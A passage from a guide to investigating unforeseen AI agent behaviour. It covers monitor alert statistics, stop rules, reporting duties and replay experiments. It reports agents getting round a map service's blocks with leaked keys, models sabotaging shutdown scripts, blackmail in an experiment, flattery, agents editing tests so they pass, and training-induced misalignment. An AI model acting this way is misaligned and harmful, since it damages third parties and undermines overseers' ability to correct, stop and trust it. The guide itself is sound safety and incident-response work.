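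Several explanations can be true together. A malicious email may work only because the instructions were vague, so finding the email shouldn't end the search. The last explanation left also needs evidence of its own, since people may not have looked very hard for others.

### How much an alert is worth

Before working through all six, the operator has to decide which observations deserve the effort. Suppose 1 run in 100 contains a serious fault. A monitor raises an alert on 80% of the faulty runs and on 2% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 runs, it will correctly flag 80 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 sound ones. The chance that a flagged run is faulty is

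80 / (80 + 198) = 28.8%

Most alerts from this fairly good monitor are therefore false, because faults are rare.

The calculation is easier to extend to more alerts if we use odds. Before the alert, the odds of a fault are 1 to 99. An alert is 40 times as likely with a fault as without one (80% divided by 2%), so it multiplies the odds by 40, giving 40 to 99, or a probability of 29%. If a second monitor is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, its alert multiplies the odds by 40 again, giving 1,600 to 99, or a probability of 94%.

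The absence of an alert is also evidence. The second monitor raises no alert on 20% of faulty runs and 98% of sound ones, so its silence divides the odds of a fault by 4.9. If the first monitor raises an alert and the second does not, the chance of a fault is 7.6%.

Now suppose the monitors belong to different teams, each of which investigates only if a fault is more likely than not. Each team puts the chance of a fault at 29% and closes its alerts. Of the 100 faulty runs, 64 set off both monitors, and nobody investigates any of them. If the teams had pooled their alerts, they would have found 68 runs with two alerts, 64 of them faulty. OpenAI also missed alerts in a mid-2026 incident, which a later section covers.

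Pooling alerts requires little more than a shared list. Each entry needs the run, time, agent version and customer or task, so that software can match alerts about the same thing. The list also needs to include minor alerts, because the calculation depends on alerts that would not justify an investigation by themselves.

The second alert adds much less evidence if the monitors tend to make the same mistakes. Two AI judges might run on the same model, or read the same inaccurate summary. As a rough approximation, suppose the second monitor copies the first in some share of runs and judges the rest independently.

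| Share of runs in which the second monitor copies the first | Chance of a fault after two alerts |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 42% |
| All | 29% |

Operators can check whether two monitors make errors independently by testing them on runs known to be sound. If each has a false-alarm rate of 2% and their errors are independent, both should flag about 4 of the same runs in 10,000. If both flag about 100, either the second monitor is copying about half of the first's false alarms, or something in the runs is triggering both. Adding a monitor that uses a different kind of evidence, such as network traffic instead of transcripts, is likely to help more than adding another judge with a new prompt.

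The result also depends on the starting figure of 1%. If only 1 run in 1,000 is faulty, the chance of a fault is 4% after one alert and 62% after two independent alerts. An operator rarely knows the starting figure well for behaviour nobody has seen before, so it's best to try a low and a high value and see whether the decision changes.

### GPT-4o: good metrics and uneasy testers

Weak signals also come from people, who can't easily quantify their unease. An example is the April 2025 update that led ChatGPT to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of GPT-4o did well in the standard pre-release tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who received it with everyone else's. Some expert testers still reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its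 tone and did not name flattery as the problem, and no pre-release test measured flattery.

OpenAI released the update because the users had reacted well to it, and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was agreeing with people too readily, including by validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce this, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

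Willison (2025), commenting on this account, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. Those results deserved less weight because people like being flattered, so a flattering model was about as likely as a better one to score well in the A/B test. A good score was therefore little evidence that the model was better rather than just flattering. Each additional measure of how much users liked the model had the same weakness.

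The testers' unease was some evidence that the update was bad, but its strength depends on how often OpenAI's testers object to updates that turn out well, which OpenAI's account does not give. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers are uneasy about 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Their unease then triples the odds of a bad update from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, a 25% chance. That isn't enough to abandon the update. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a 25% risk would have justified trying the update on a small group for a few more days and creating a new test for whatever was bothering the testers.

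OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. It gave no results from versions with one change removed, so its explanation remains a plausible hypothesis. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it fixed the problem without showing which changes had caused it.

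The company promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for flattery. The first promise is more relevant to unforeseen behaviour, since a test for flattery will not catch the next unexpected problem.

### Moltbook: emergence that people had steered

Moltbook, a discussion forum open only to AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have claimed consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos against humanity. Journalists and some prominent technologists took this as a sign of emergent behaviour. The obvious alternative was that people had told the agents what to post.

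Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, whose software wakes an agent at regular intervals of four hours or more to read the forum and perhaps post. A person who prompts an agent by hand breaks that rhythm. Li measured each account's regularity by the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

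Gaps of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours between an agent's posts give a coefficient of variation of 0.09. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but give a coefficient of 1.16. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group, and 29.9% in between. Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and none came from a clearly regular account. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all came from irregular accounts. Another theme, agents' talk of "my human", echoed a phrase in the instructions that Moltbook gave to every agent.

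The percentages are less reliable than they look, because Li had no posts of known origin and 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify. An agent can post irregularly after a server failure or a retry by its harness. Regular posting doesn't prove autonomy either, since a person can write a script that runs on a schedule. Four accounts produced about 32% of the comments Li had collected by 5 February, often within seconds of one another, and Li attributes them to a coordinated bot farm.

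Li's main check used a shutdown after a security breach, when every account needed new login credentials. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, which Li interprets as people returning first. But elsewhere Li writes that the agents with regular timing returned before the human operators and needed no reconfiguration. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although the stated start and end times are nearly 68 hours apart. Several themes became less common afterwards, but themes on a new forum tend to fade even without a shutdown.

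Even so, Li's conclusion about the famous posts is reasonable because other evidence supports it. Security researchers at the company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent, so nobody could treat a post as evidence of what an agent would do by itself.

An agent's behaviour can also be partly emergent and partly the result of human influence. The owner of an OpenClaw agent describes its personality in a file called SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites research in which this file affected behaviour far more than feedback from other agents did. It adds that agents with permission to edit the file have sometimes drifted into hostile behaviour. An operator who finds that a person influenced an agent should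 therefore ask which part of the agent's behaviour that influence explains.

### The agents on Tencent Cloud

In October 2026 a group of outside researchers called the Swarmchasers found AI agents trying to extract information from Amap, the map service of the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents' operator had either missed this unforeseen behaviour or failed to stop it. A typical task was to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most Amap users choose. When Amap blocked their automated requests, the agents tried to get round its protections, for example by routing requests through other websites and using access keys that somebody had left in public code. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that most attempts failed and that the researchers found no evidence that the agents breached Amap's main safeguards.

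The activity ran from 28 September to 8 October. The Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on 4 October and a full one on 14 October. On 16 October Tencent, a Chinese technology company, said that the agents had been part of its evaluations of other companies' models and that some had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior". It said that its review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and that it was tightening network controls and monitoring.

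The six checks fit this case well, starting with measurement. Press accounts of the researchers' work give 2,048 scans up to 4 October, 2,372 reports up to the same date, and either "more than 2,600" or 2,818 attempts for the whole period. Scans, reports and attempts are different units, so a rise from one figure to another doesn't mean that activity increased.

The researchers also had to decide which records belonged to the agents. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* that they left out a single scan from 25 August. Of the 16 online inboxes that collected the agents' results, 15 had been set up from Tencent Cloud. The other came from Iraq and appeared to belong to a person. One request reached an inbox 35 seconds before that inbox's address appeared anywhere public, so a passer-by could not have sent it.

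A person had set the tasks, but nothing published so far suggests that anybody asked for the workarounds or planted hostile text. The instructions look like a bigger part of the cause. TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* points out that only Amap displayed the data, and that an agent without a proper browser had almost no legitimate way past Amap's defences. Such an agent could almost never answer correctly without doing something it shouldn't. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, told Mint by way of comparison that somebody who asks an agent for a bank balance but forgets to supply the password does not want it to hack into the bank.

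In September the research organisation Transluce had already described agents using the same public scanning service to get round limits on their internet access. It linked some of that activity to OpenAI's agents, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026). The Amap case looks like a known behaviour in a new place, brought on by a task with no permitted solution. Only Tencent could test this properly, by rerunning the tasks with an explicit instruction to give up if access is refused.

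Identifying the model proved much harder. The name of a server in the agents' traffic pointed to Tencent's own Hunyuan models, which Tencent says were not involved. When the researchers contacted the agents, some claimed to be Anthropic's Claude. Exame's *Eu sou o Claude* (2026) describes two tests of that claim. In one, the researchers compared 426 of the agents' programs with code that 12 models wrote under similar restrictions. The agents' programs never used capital letters in a line that usually opens a web page, while 79% to 97% of the programs by Claude models did.

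The researchers also asked several models who they were. With no system prompt, Tencent's Hy3 claimed to be Claude in 29 of 36 attempts. If a real Claude model always gave its correct name, that answer would be only about 1.2 times as likely from Claude as from Hy3, so it would barely change the odds that a model was Claude rather than Hy3. Hy3 never made the claim in 12 attempts in Chinese, so the strength of this evidence also depends on the language of the question. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the researchers thought it more likely that the harness told the agents to call themselves Claude Code, but could not prove it.

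Evidence about whether the agents coordinated calls for the same caution. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked one agent about the group, it replied that it was a single assistant answering one factual question. An agent in a separate run would have no way of knowing about the others. Tencent's finding is more reliable if its staff examined complete logs, but the company has not published any.

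### Probe, sense, respond

The Swarmchasers made contact by adding hidden text to their report, which invited agents to write to an inbox. They tried something small and watched what happened, an approach that the management consultant Dave Snowden recommends for problems whose causes become clear only in hindsight. His framework is called Cynefin, a Welsh word for a familiar habitat. Snowden and Mary Boone made it widely known with "A Leader's Framework for Decision Making", published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. It matches the order of work to the kind of problem:

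| Kind of problem | Cause and effect | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Obvious to everyone | Sense, categorise, respond |
| Complicated | Experts can work them out | Sense, analyse, respond |
| Complex | Visible only in hindsight | Probe, sense, respond |
| Chaotic | No stable pattern to find | Act, sense, respond |

A fifth category covers situations in which people don't yet know which of the others applies. An agent's missing permission is a clear problem, and a bug in its harness is a complicated one. Behaviour that depends on several agents and a shared folder may be complex, because analysing each part separately will not reveal it. When an agent is sending payments to strangers, the first step is to act.

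Critics say the framework has ambiguous terms, lacks a rigorous foundation, and is hard to apply. The difficulty of applying it is serious here, because an operator usually learns whether a problem was complicated or complex by solving it. Calling a problem complex can also become an excuse for skipping ordinary analysis. The six checks deal with part of this objection, because an operator can do most of the first two by reading records, without changing the live system.

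When reading isn't enough, a probe should be small and easy to reverse, and someone should write down beforehand what each result would mean. For example, the operator of the code-repair agent that edits tests could make the test files read-only in a random 5% of runs for two days. If the agent reports that it can't complete the task, read-only files may be a good permanent fix. If it looks for another way to make the test pass, the problem is wider than file permissions. Restoring the old setting takes a minute, and the other 95% of runs provide a comparison group.

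A probe can also change the behaviour it is meant to observe. According to TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!*, the Swarmchasers' hidden text contained inaccurate claims, including that the service had already helped other agents and could connect them to an assistant able to control a computer. An agent that believed this might try things it otherwise would not. The researchers learned something from the replies, but records from after the agents found the text are poorer evidence of how they behaved undisturbed. For the same reason, an operator should log the start and end of every probe and avoid running two at once on the same agents.

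### Stop rules and the order of repair

People make poor decisions about stopping a system while customers are complaining and nobody knows the cause. Stop rules let them decide in advance, when they are calmer. Each rule needs a trigger that doesn't depend on knowing the cause, a first step, and a condition for starting again. It should also name someone who can act without asking permission, including at weekends. For the code-repair agent, the rules might look like this.

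| Trigger | First step | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to get into an outside system that its task does not require | Cut network access for every run that uses the same harness | The gap is closed, and a deliberate attempt to use it fails |
| Two independent monitors flag the same run | Freeze that run and any others that share its files | A reviewer explains the alerts or removes the permission involved |
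| The cumulative sum for edited tests raises an alarm | Make test files read-only and keep working | Reviewers have read a sample of the flagged runs |

The first rule would have applied to the agents on Tencent Cloud on the first day they used workarounds, if anyone at Tencent had been monitoring their traffic. The agents ran for nearly a week before outsiders noticed, and kept running for four days after the preliminary report.

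Stopping an agent must not depend on its cooperation. The Meta researcher whose agent was deleting her email sent it several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she ended the process by hand. A stop control should act from outside the agent by suspending its process, withdrawing its credentials or cutting its network connection.

Stopping an agent and repairing it are separate steps, and the operator should save the evidence in between. Withdrawing credentials leaves most of the evidence intact. Deleting the agent's workspace, clearing its memory or installing a new version may destroy the only copy of the conditions that mattered. Unless people are in danger, a sensible order is:

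1. Suspend the affected runs without shutting them down.
2. Copy the agents' memory, the shared files, the queue of pending tasks and the exact versions and settings.
3. Halt any automatic deletion of logs, including those of other agents active at the time.
4. Make the smallest repair that stops the harm, and record when it took effect.
5. Keep the old version in isolation for experiments on which conditions mattered.

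In April 2025, OpenAI first introduced a new system prompt, which was a quick and reversible change, and then returned fully to the old version of the model. It made both changes within two days, which left little time to measure how much the new prompt had achieved.

### The cost of needless pauses

Every stop rule will sometimes halt an agent that was working properly. The two monitors from earlier show how much the choice of rule matters. In 10,000 runs, 100 of them faulty, and with independent errors, the results are:

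| Pause a run when | Pauses | Needless pauses | Faulty runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor alerts | 488 | 392 | 96 |
| The first monitor alerts | 278 | 198 | 80 |
| Both monitors alert | 68 | 4 | 64 |

No row is best for every operator. A pause makes financial sense when

chance of a fault × harm that the pause would prevent > cost of the pause

Suppose stopping the whole service costs $20,000 and would prevent $200,000 of harm if the fault is real. The operator should stop it whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. A single alert, which puts the chance at 29%, is enough if the second monitor hasn't reported yet. If the second monitor has checked and found nothing, the chance drops to 7.6%, and stopping the service would cost more than it saves on average. But if cutting network access costs only $1,000 and would prevent the same harm, it is worthwhile at any chance above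 0.5%, so the operator should still do that at 7.6%.

Some of the harm from pausing a system is hard to measure in money. Staff who are tired of false alarms may quietly raise the alarm threshold, and customers may switch to a tool with less monitoring. Stopping an agent that schedules hospital appointments can also do harm, so the operator needs a manual fallback before it sets a strict rule. These are good reasons to make pauses shorter and narrower and to count the needless ones. They are weaker reasons for having no rule, because delay also does harm, often to other people such as Alibaba, which had no say in how long Tencent's agents kept running.

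A pause could last for months if the operator insists on knowing the cause before restarting. It is often enough to remove the permission that made the harm possible, restart the system, and widen access again in stages.

### Duties to report and to keep logs

Some incidents also trigger legal deadlines. These were the main AI-specific rules in the European Union, California and New York as of October 2026.

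| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, or in regulated products | Keep automatic logs for at least six months. Providers report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
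| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computation | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 |

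Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules that July, so operators should recheck the dates before relying on them.

Most odd observations fall below these thresholds. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's covers death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nothing published about the Amap agents clearly meets California's definition, so an operator that investigated only when legally required would have ignored their behaviour.

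The two state laws are also aimed at developers, so a bank that rents a model will usually have no duty under them, though it may have other duties. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that controls personal data must report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This applies even if an agent caused the breach. A contract may also require the bank to notify customers or the model's developer.

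Neither state law sets a general period for keeping agents' transcripts. The EU's six-month period for high-risk systems is much longer than the 30 days some developers keep data by default, and operators elsewhere could sensibly adopt it as a minimum. Under the AI Act, a provider must also inform the authorities of a serious incident before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule does not yet apply in practice, but an operator can already include the same restriction in its own incident plan, with an exception for steps that stop continuing harm.

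## Testing which conditions produced the behaviour

Once an operator has stopped the harm and kept a copy of the old system, it can run experiments to find out why the behaviour happened, because the right repair depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the software faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way round the filter. *Why did my model do that* calls such investigations model forensics, and they can show that the cause was innocent or malicious.

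Often several conditions had to combine to produce the behaviour. In "Causes and Conditions" (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie gives the example of a house fire started by a short circuit. The short circuit would not have burned the house down without flammable material nearby, or with a working sprinkler. An overturned oil stove could have started a fire without a short circuit. On Mackie's account, a cause is typically a necessary part of a combination of conditions that was enough to produce the effect, though other combinations could have produced it too.

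Because a language model's output varies by chance, even the full combination of conditions may produce the behaviour in only one run in eight. A contributing condition is therefore one whose removal would have made the behaviour less likely, whether or not it is sufficient alone.

### Chains of causes and systems of controls

Investigators often explain an accident by tracing the chain of events that led to it. Hoffmann (2025) does this for AI in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, calling the events between a system's deployment and the damage a "chain of harm". From more than 200 incidents, she derived six mechanisms: harm by design, misuse, attacks, AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a system in a particular setting. The main advantage of this approach is that it identifies who could have prevented the harm. For example, rules for developers can prevent harm by design,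 but misuse calls for measures aimed at users.

Hoffmann acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once, as when a model performs badly and the people supervising it also fail. A chain represents this poorly because it puts one event after another. It also has no natural starting point. An investigator could trace an edited test back to the agent's command, the impossible task, or the manager's Friday deadline.

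Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed an alternative in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a problem of control. A system has constraints that must hold, and people or software that should enforce them. Accidents happen when a control is missing or inadequate, or when the person or software in control has an incorrect model of the system. This can happen even when every component works as specified. Investigators think NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999, when the software interpreted a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

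In a systems analysis of the code-repair agent that edits tests, investigators would ask why the agent could write to the test files, why nobody had noticed that the task was impossible, and why reviewers accepted a passing test without checking what had changed.

Blaming the whole system could leave nobody in particular responsible for repairing it, so Leveson would say the analysis isn't finished until each constraint belongs to someone. One team might own file permissions, and whoever writes the tasks might have to check that they are solvable. The team that makes a repair need not be the one most to blame. If removing any one of three conditions would stop the behaviour, the job can go to the team that can do it most easily and reliably.

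This reply is convincing only if people know which conditions matter. A systems analysis can easily produce thirty recommendations without identifying the five that would have prevented the incident. Experiments can help narrow the list.

### A replay with two conditions

In a replay, the operator runs a recorded situation again, either unchanged or with one condition altered, to see how often the behaviour returns. Suppose the code-repair agent edited a test during an impossible task. It also had access to storage that it shared with earlier runs, one of which had left behind a script for editing tests. The operator replays the situation with and without each of these conditions. These are the (invented) shares of runs in which the agent edits a test:

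| | Solvable task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| **No shared storage** | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| **Shared storage** | 0.2% | 12% |

By itself, the impossible task adds 0.2 percentage points to the starting rate of 0.1%, and shared storage adds 0.1 points. If their effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 0.4%. The interaction is the difference between this and the actual rate:

12 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 11.6 percentage points

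Some investigators prefer to multiply the effects rather than add them. The impossible task triples the starting rate and shared storage doubles it, so we might expect both together to give six times the starting rate, or 0.6%. The actual rate is 20 times this expected rate, so the conditions interact by either method. A report should state which method it uses, because the two can disagree. If the rates were 1% with neither condition, 3% with the impossible task, 2% with shared storage and 6% with both, there would be an interaction of 2 points by addition and none by multiplication.

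Replacing the impossible task with a solvable one lowers the rate from 12% to 0.2%, a reduction of 98.3%. Removing shared storage instead lowers it to 0.3%, a reduction of 97.5%. Either change nearly eliminates the behaviour, so the reductions add up to 196% and can't be read as shares of the cause. Averaging each condition's effect over the two orders in which the conditions could have been added gives shares that do add up correctly, with 6.0 percentage points for the impossible task and 5.9 for shared storage. However, readers would probably conclude from this split that fixing one condition only halves the problem.

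Many people would start with a clean setup, add one suspected condition at a time, and probably dismiss both conditions. In 500 runs of each setup, the expected number of edits is 0.5 with neither condition, 1.5 with only the impossible task and 1 with only shared storage. These differences are too small to show up clearly.

Starting with the full setup and removing one condition at a time works much better here, but it fails when conditions can substitute for each other. Suppose the script is also in the agent's own memory. Deleting either copy leaves the rate at 12%, because the agent can still find the other. To detect both patterns, the operator has to test different combinations of conditions.

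### Running the experiment

1. **Reproduce the behaviour.** Restore the model version, harness, files and permissions, and run the situation unchanged. As Mirto and colleagues note, an agent can take different paths from the same starting state, so the aim is to measure a rate rather than to get an identical run. If the behaviour never returns, the restored setup probably lacks something that mattered. It also helps to replay from several points in the transcript. If the agent edits a test in 40% of replays that start just after it opened a certain file, but in 3% of those that start just before, the file is a good suspect.

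2. **List the conditions that could have mattered.** The system, contextual and cognitive factors described earlier are a useful checklist. Mirto and colleagues observe that failures often arise from the way planning, memory, tools, users and other agents work together, so the list should cover the connections between components as well as the components. For each condition, write down what its absence would look like. "No shared storage" could mean an empty folder or no folder, and the agent might react differently to each.

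3. **Vary the conditions jointly.** Two conditions make four setups, and five make 32. If 32 is too many, the operator can run only the 16 setups that contain one, three or all five of the conditions. Each condition is then present in eight setups and absent in eight, so every run helps to measure the effect of every condition. The drawback is that this design cannot separate the interaction of any two conditions from the joint interaction of the other three. If the results depend on that distinction, the operator has to run some of the missing setups.

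4. **Choose the number of runs.** This depends on what the operator needs to decide. If the rate were still 12%, there would be only a 4% chance of seeing no cases in 25 runs. Twenty-five clean runs after removing a condition are therefore good evidence that the rate has fallen. Telling 0.3% from 0.1% would take about 7,800 runs of each setup for an 80% chance of success, and the answer would rarely change the repair.

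5. **Confirm the result on fresh cases.** An operator that tests 20 irrelevant conditions, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to matter. Choose new tasks that share the suspected conditions, write down the expected rates, and then run them.

Replays need copies of any outside services involved, since an agent that broke into another company's system the first time may do so again. But a copy can look artificial, and models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. If the behaviour occurred in 5% of live runs but only 0.5% of replays under the same conditions, one possible reason is that the model recognised the test. The operator can check this by making the copies more realistic and seeing whether the gap closes.

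An agent's recognition that it is being tested is especially misleading when it varies between setups. Suppose the operator replaces a busy shared folder with an empty one called "test", and the agent stops editing tests. The cause could be the missing script or the suspicious folder name. Counting how often the chain of thought mentions being tested in each setup will reveal some of these problems, but not when the agent is suspicious without saying so.

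Operators can also use what they learn from replays to improve testing before release. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that an agent cannot solve within the permitted limits. Such an exercise can show what an agent does when a task has no permitted solution, which tests made up only of solvable tasks cannot.

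### Apparent resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did this frequently, sometimes even after being warned to allow the shutdown. Many readers wondered whether the models had a survival drive. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested whether unclear instructions could explain the sabotage. They mainly studied Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

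The agent had to request maths problems one at a time by running a command and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the agent down. If it obeyed, it could not submit its answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted an episode as compliant only if the agent requested the next problem immediately. They then varied the instructions and the timing.

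| Setup | Episodes | Agent did not comply immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, with no advance instruction | 1,000 | 93% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 1,000 | 16% |
| Advance instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 1,000 | 0% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 1,000 | 0% |
| Shutdown comes after the agent has submitted its answers | 1,000 | 0% |

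The 93% includes harmless delays, such as saving results or trying to submit answers early. In the 16% of episodes that failed despite the advance instruction, some agents only looked at files, but others tried to rename the shutdown script or remove permission to run it. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its rates are not comparable with these.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda drew their hypothesis from Gemini's chains of thought. Whenever Gemini failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least avoid losing its work. They tested this by removing the ambiguity in the instructions and, separately, the conflict between the task and the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared each time, so in this environment it seems to have required both. They also tried the clarified instructions on o3 and o4-mini, which they had not used to develop the wording, and saw no resistance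 in 500 episodes.

The clarified message stated which instruction had priority, but it also told the agent to keep requesting problems, because the agent had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by stopping without running any command. Some of the failures were therefore attempts to comply, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from stating the priority. Testing a version with only one of the two changes would have settled this.

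Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. This happened in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant episodes with one. These agents may have been trying to solve what looked like a puzzle.

Some clear instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Palisade found this with its own clarified prompts, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda got the same result with those prompts in their own environment. For almost any behaviour, an investigator who tries enough wordings will find one that suppresses it, so the report should include how many wordings failed.

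A critic in the online discussion of the study argued that the instruction might have overridden a motive without removing it. The agent could still have reasoned that being shut down would prevent it from reaching its goal, and obeyed because the instruction was stronger. Nanda's side replied that instructions can control an agent's pursuit of a goal someone has just set, which makes it less worrying than a lasting goal of survival. Another reader cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement, even without a conflicting goal.

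Rajamanoharan and Nanda say this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for survival, so they do not claim to have ruled one out. Someone who runs a similar agent does not need to settle that question to use their result. They can state which instruction takes priority and test the exact wording in the agent's own harness.

### Changing only the purpose of the training data

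The conditions that produce a behaviour may also lie in a model's training. Betley and colleagues, whose work on insecure code was cited earlier as an example of emergent behaviour, used two control datasets to find out which feature of their data made the model misbehave. The original data paired ordinary programming requests with answers that contained insecure code and no warning to the user. One control paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

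*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) confirms that the answers in the insecure and educational datasets are identical, so any difference between models trained on them must come from the requests or from chance. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. Writing flawed code wasn't enough to cause it, and the lack of an innocent reason for the code also seemed to matter.

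Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found that the educational control was not as harmless as it had looked. They trained GPT-4.1 on each control dataset with seven random seeds, then asked questions on subjects such as gender roles, each with and without added text about preparing materials for a class. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Plain question | Question with a teaching purpose |
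|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The pattern matches the invented example, although the rates are lower. Neither the data nor the wording had a visible effect alone. The original evaluation covered only the plain questions, so it could not have revealed the interaction. The result also depends on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the same conditions.

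Other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues produced larger interactions. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary, helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code. GPT-4o without this training gave no misaligned answers with that prompt. In a similar experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, and the 20% that involved fish contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

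These interactions also complicate a promising remedy. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and leaving it out afterwards. The model learns the narrow behaviour but misbehaves much less on other subjects. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could bring the misbehaviour back, including one that told the model to seek the truth. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, before training on risky advice, the rate of misbehaviour was the same, at or near zero, for a standard prompt and three versions of it with added cues. After the training, every cue raised the rate.

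An operator can't test every prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour if they produce internal activity similar to that of the training prompt, which suggests testing those prompts first. Someone without access to the model's internals can start with prompts that resemble the training data in subject, format or wording.

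Random variation is a serious problem in all such experiments. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to answer as Hitler when a question used a certain format, with an inoculation prompt to suppress this. They then asked each copy its name, using a system prompt that told it to be funny when role-playing. Some copies never answered "Hitler", while others did so in up to 90% of replies. Asking one copy a thousand more questions would not have revealed this difference, so an experiment on training needs several separately trained models, just as an experiment on a prompt needs several runs.

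### Tracing a trait to a stage of training

A developer can find out when a trait appeared by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and compared the two versions at each stage. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the insecure version had learned 93% of the intended skill after 8 of 40 training steps but was still about as well aligned as the secure one, and it became misaligned later. Across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill by the last checkpoint where misalignment was not statistically detectable.

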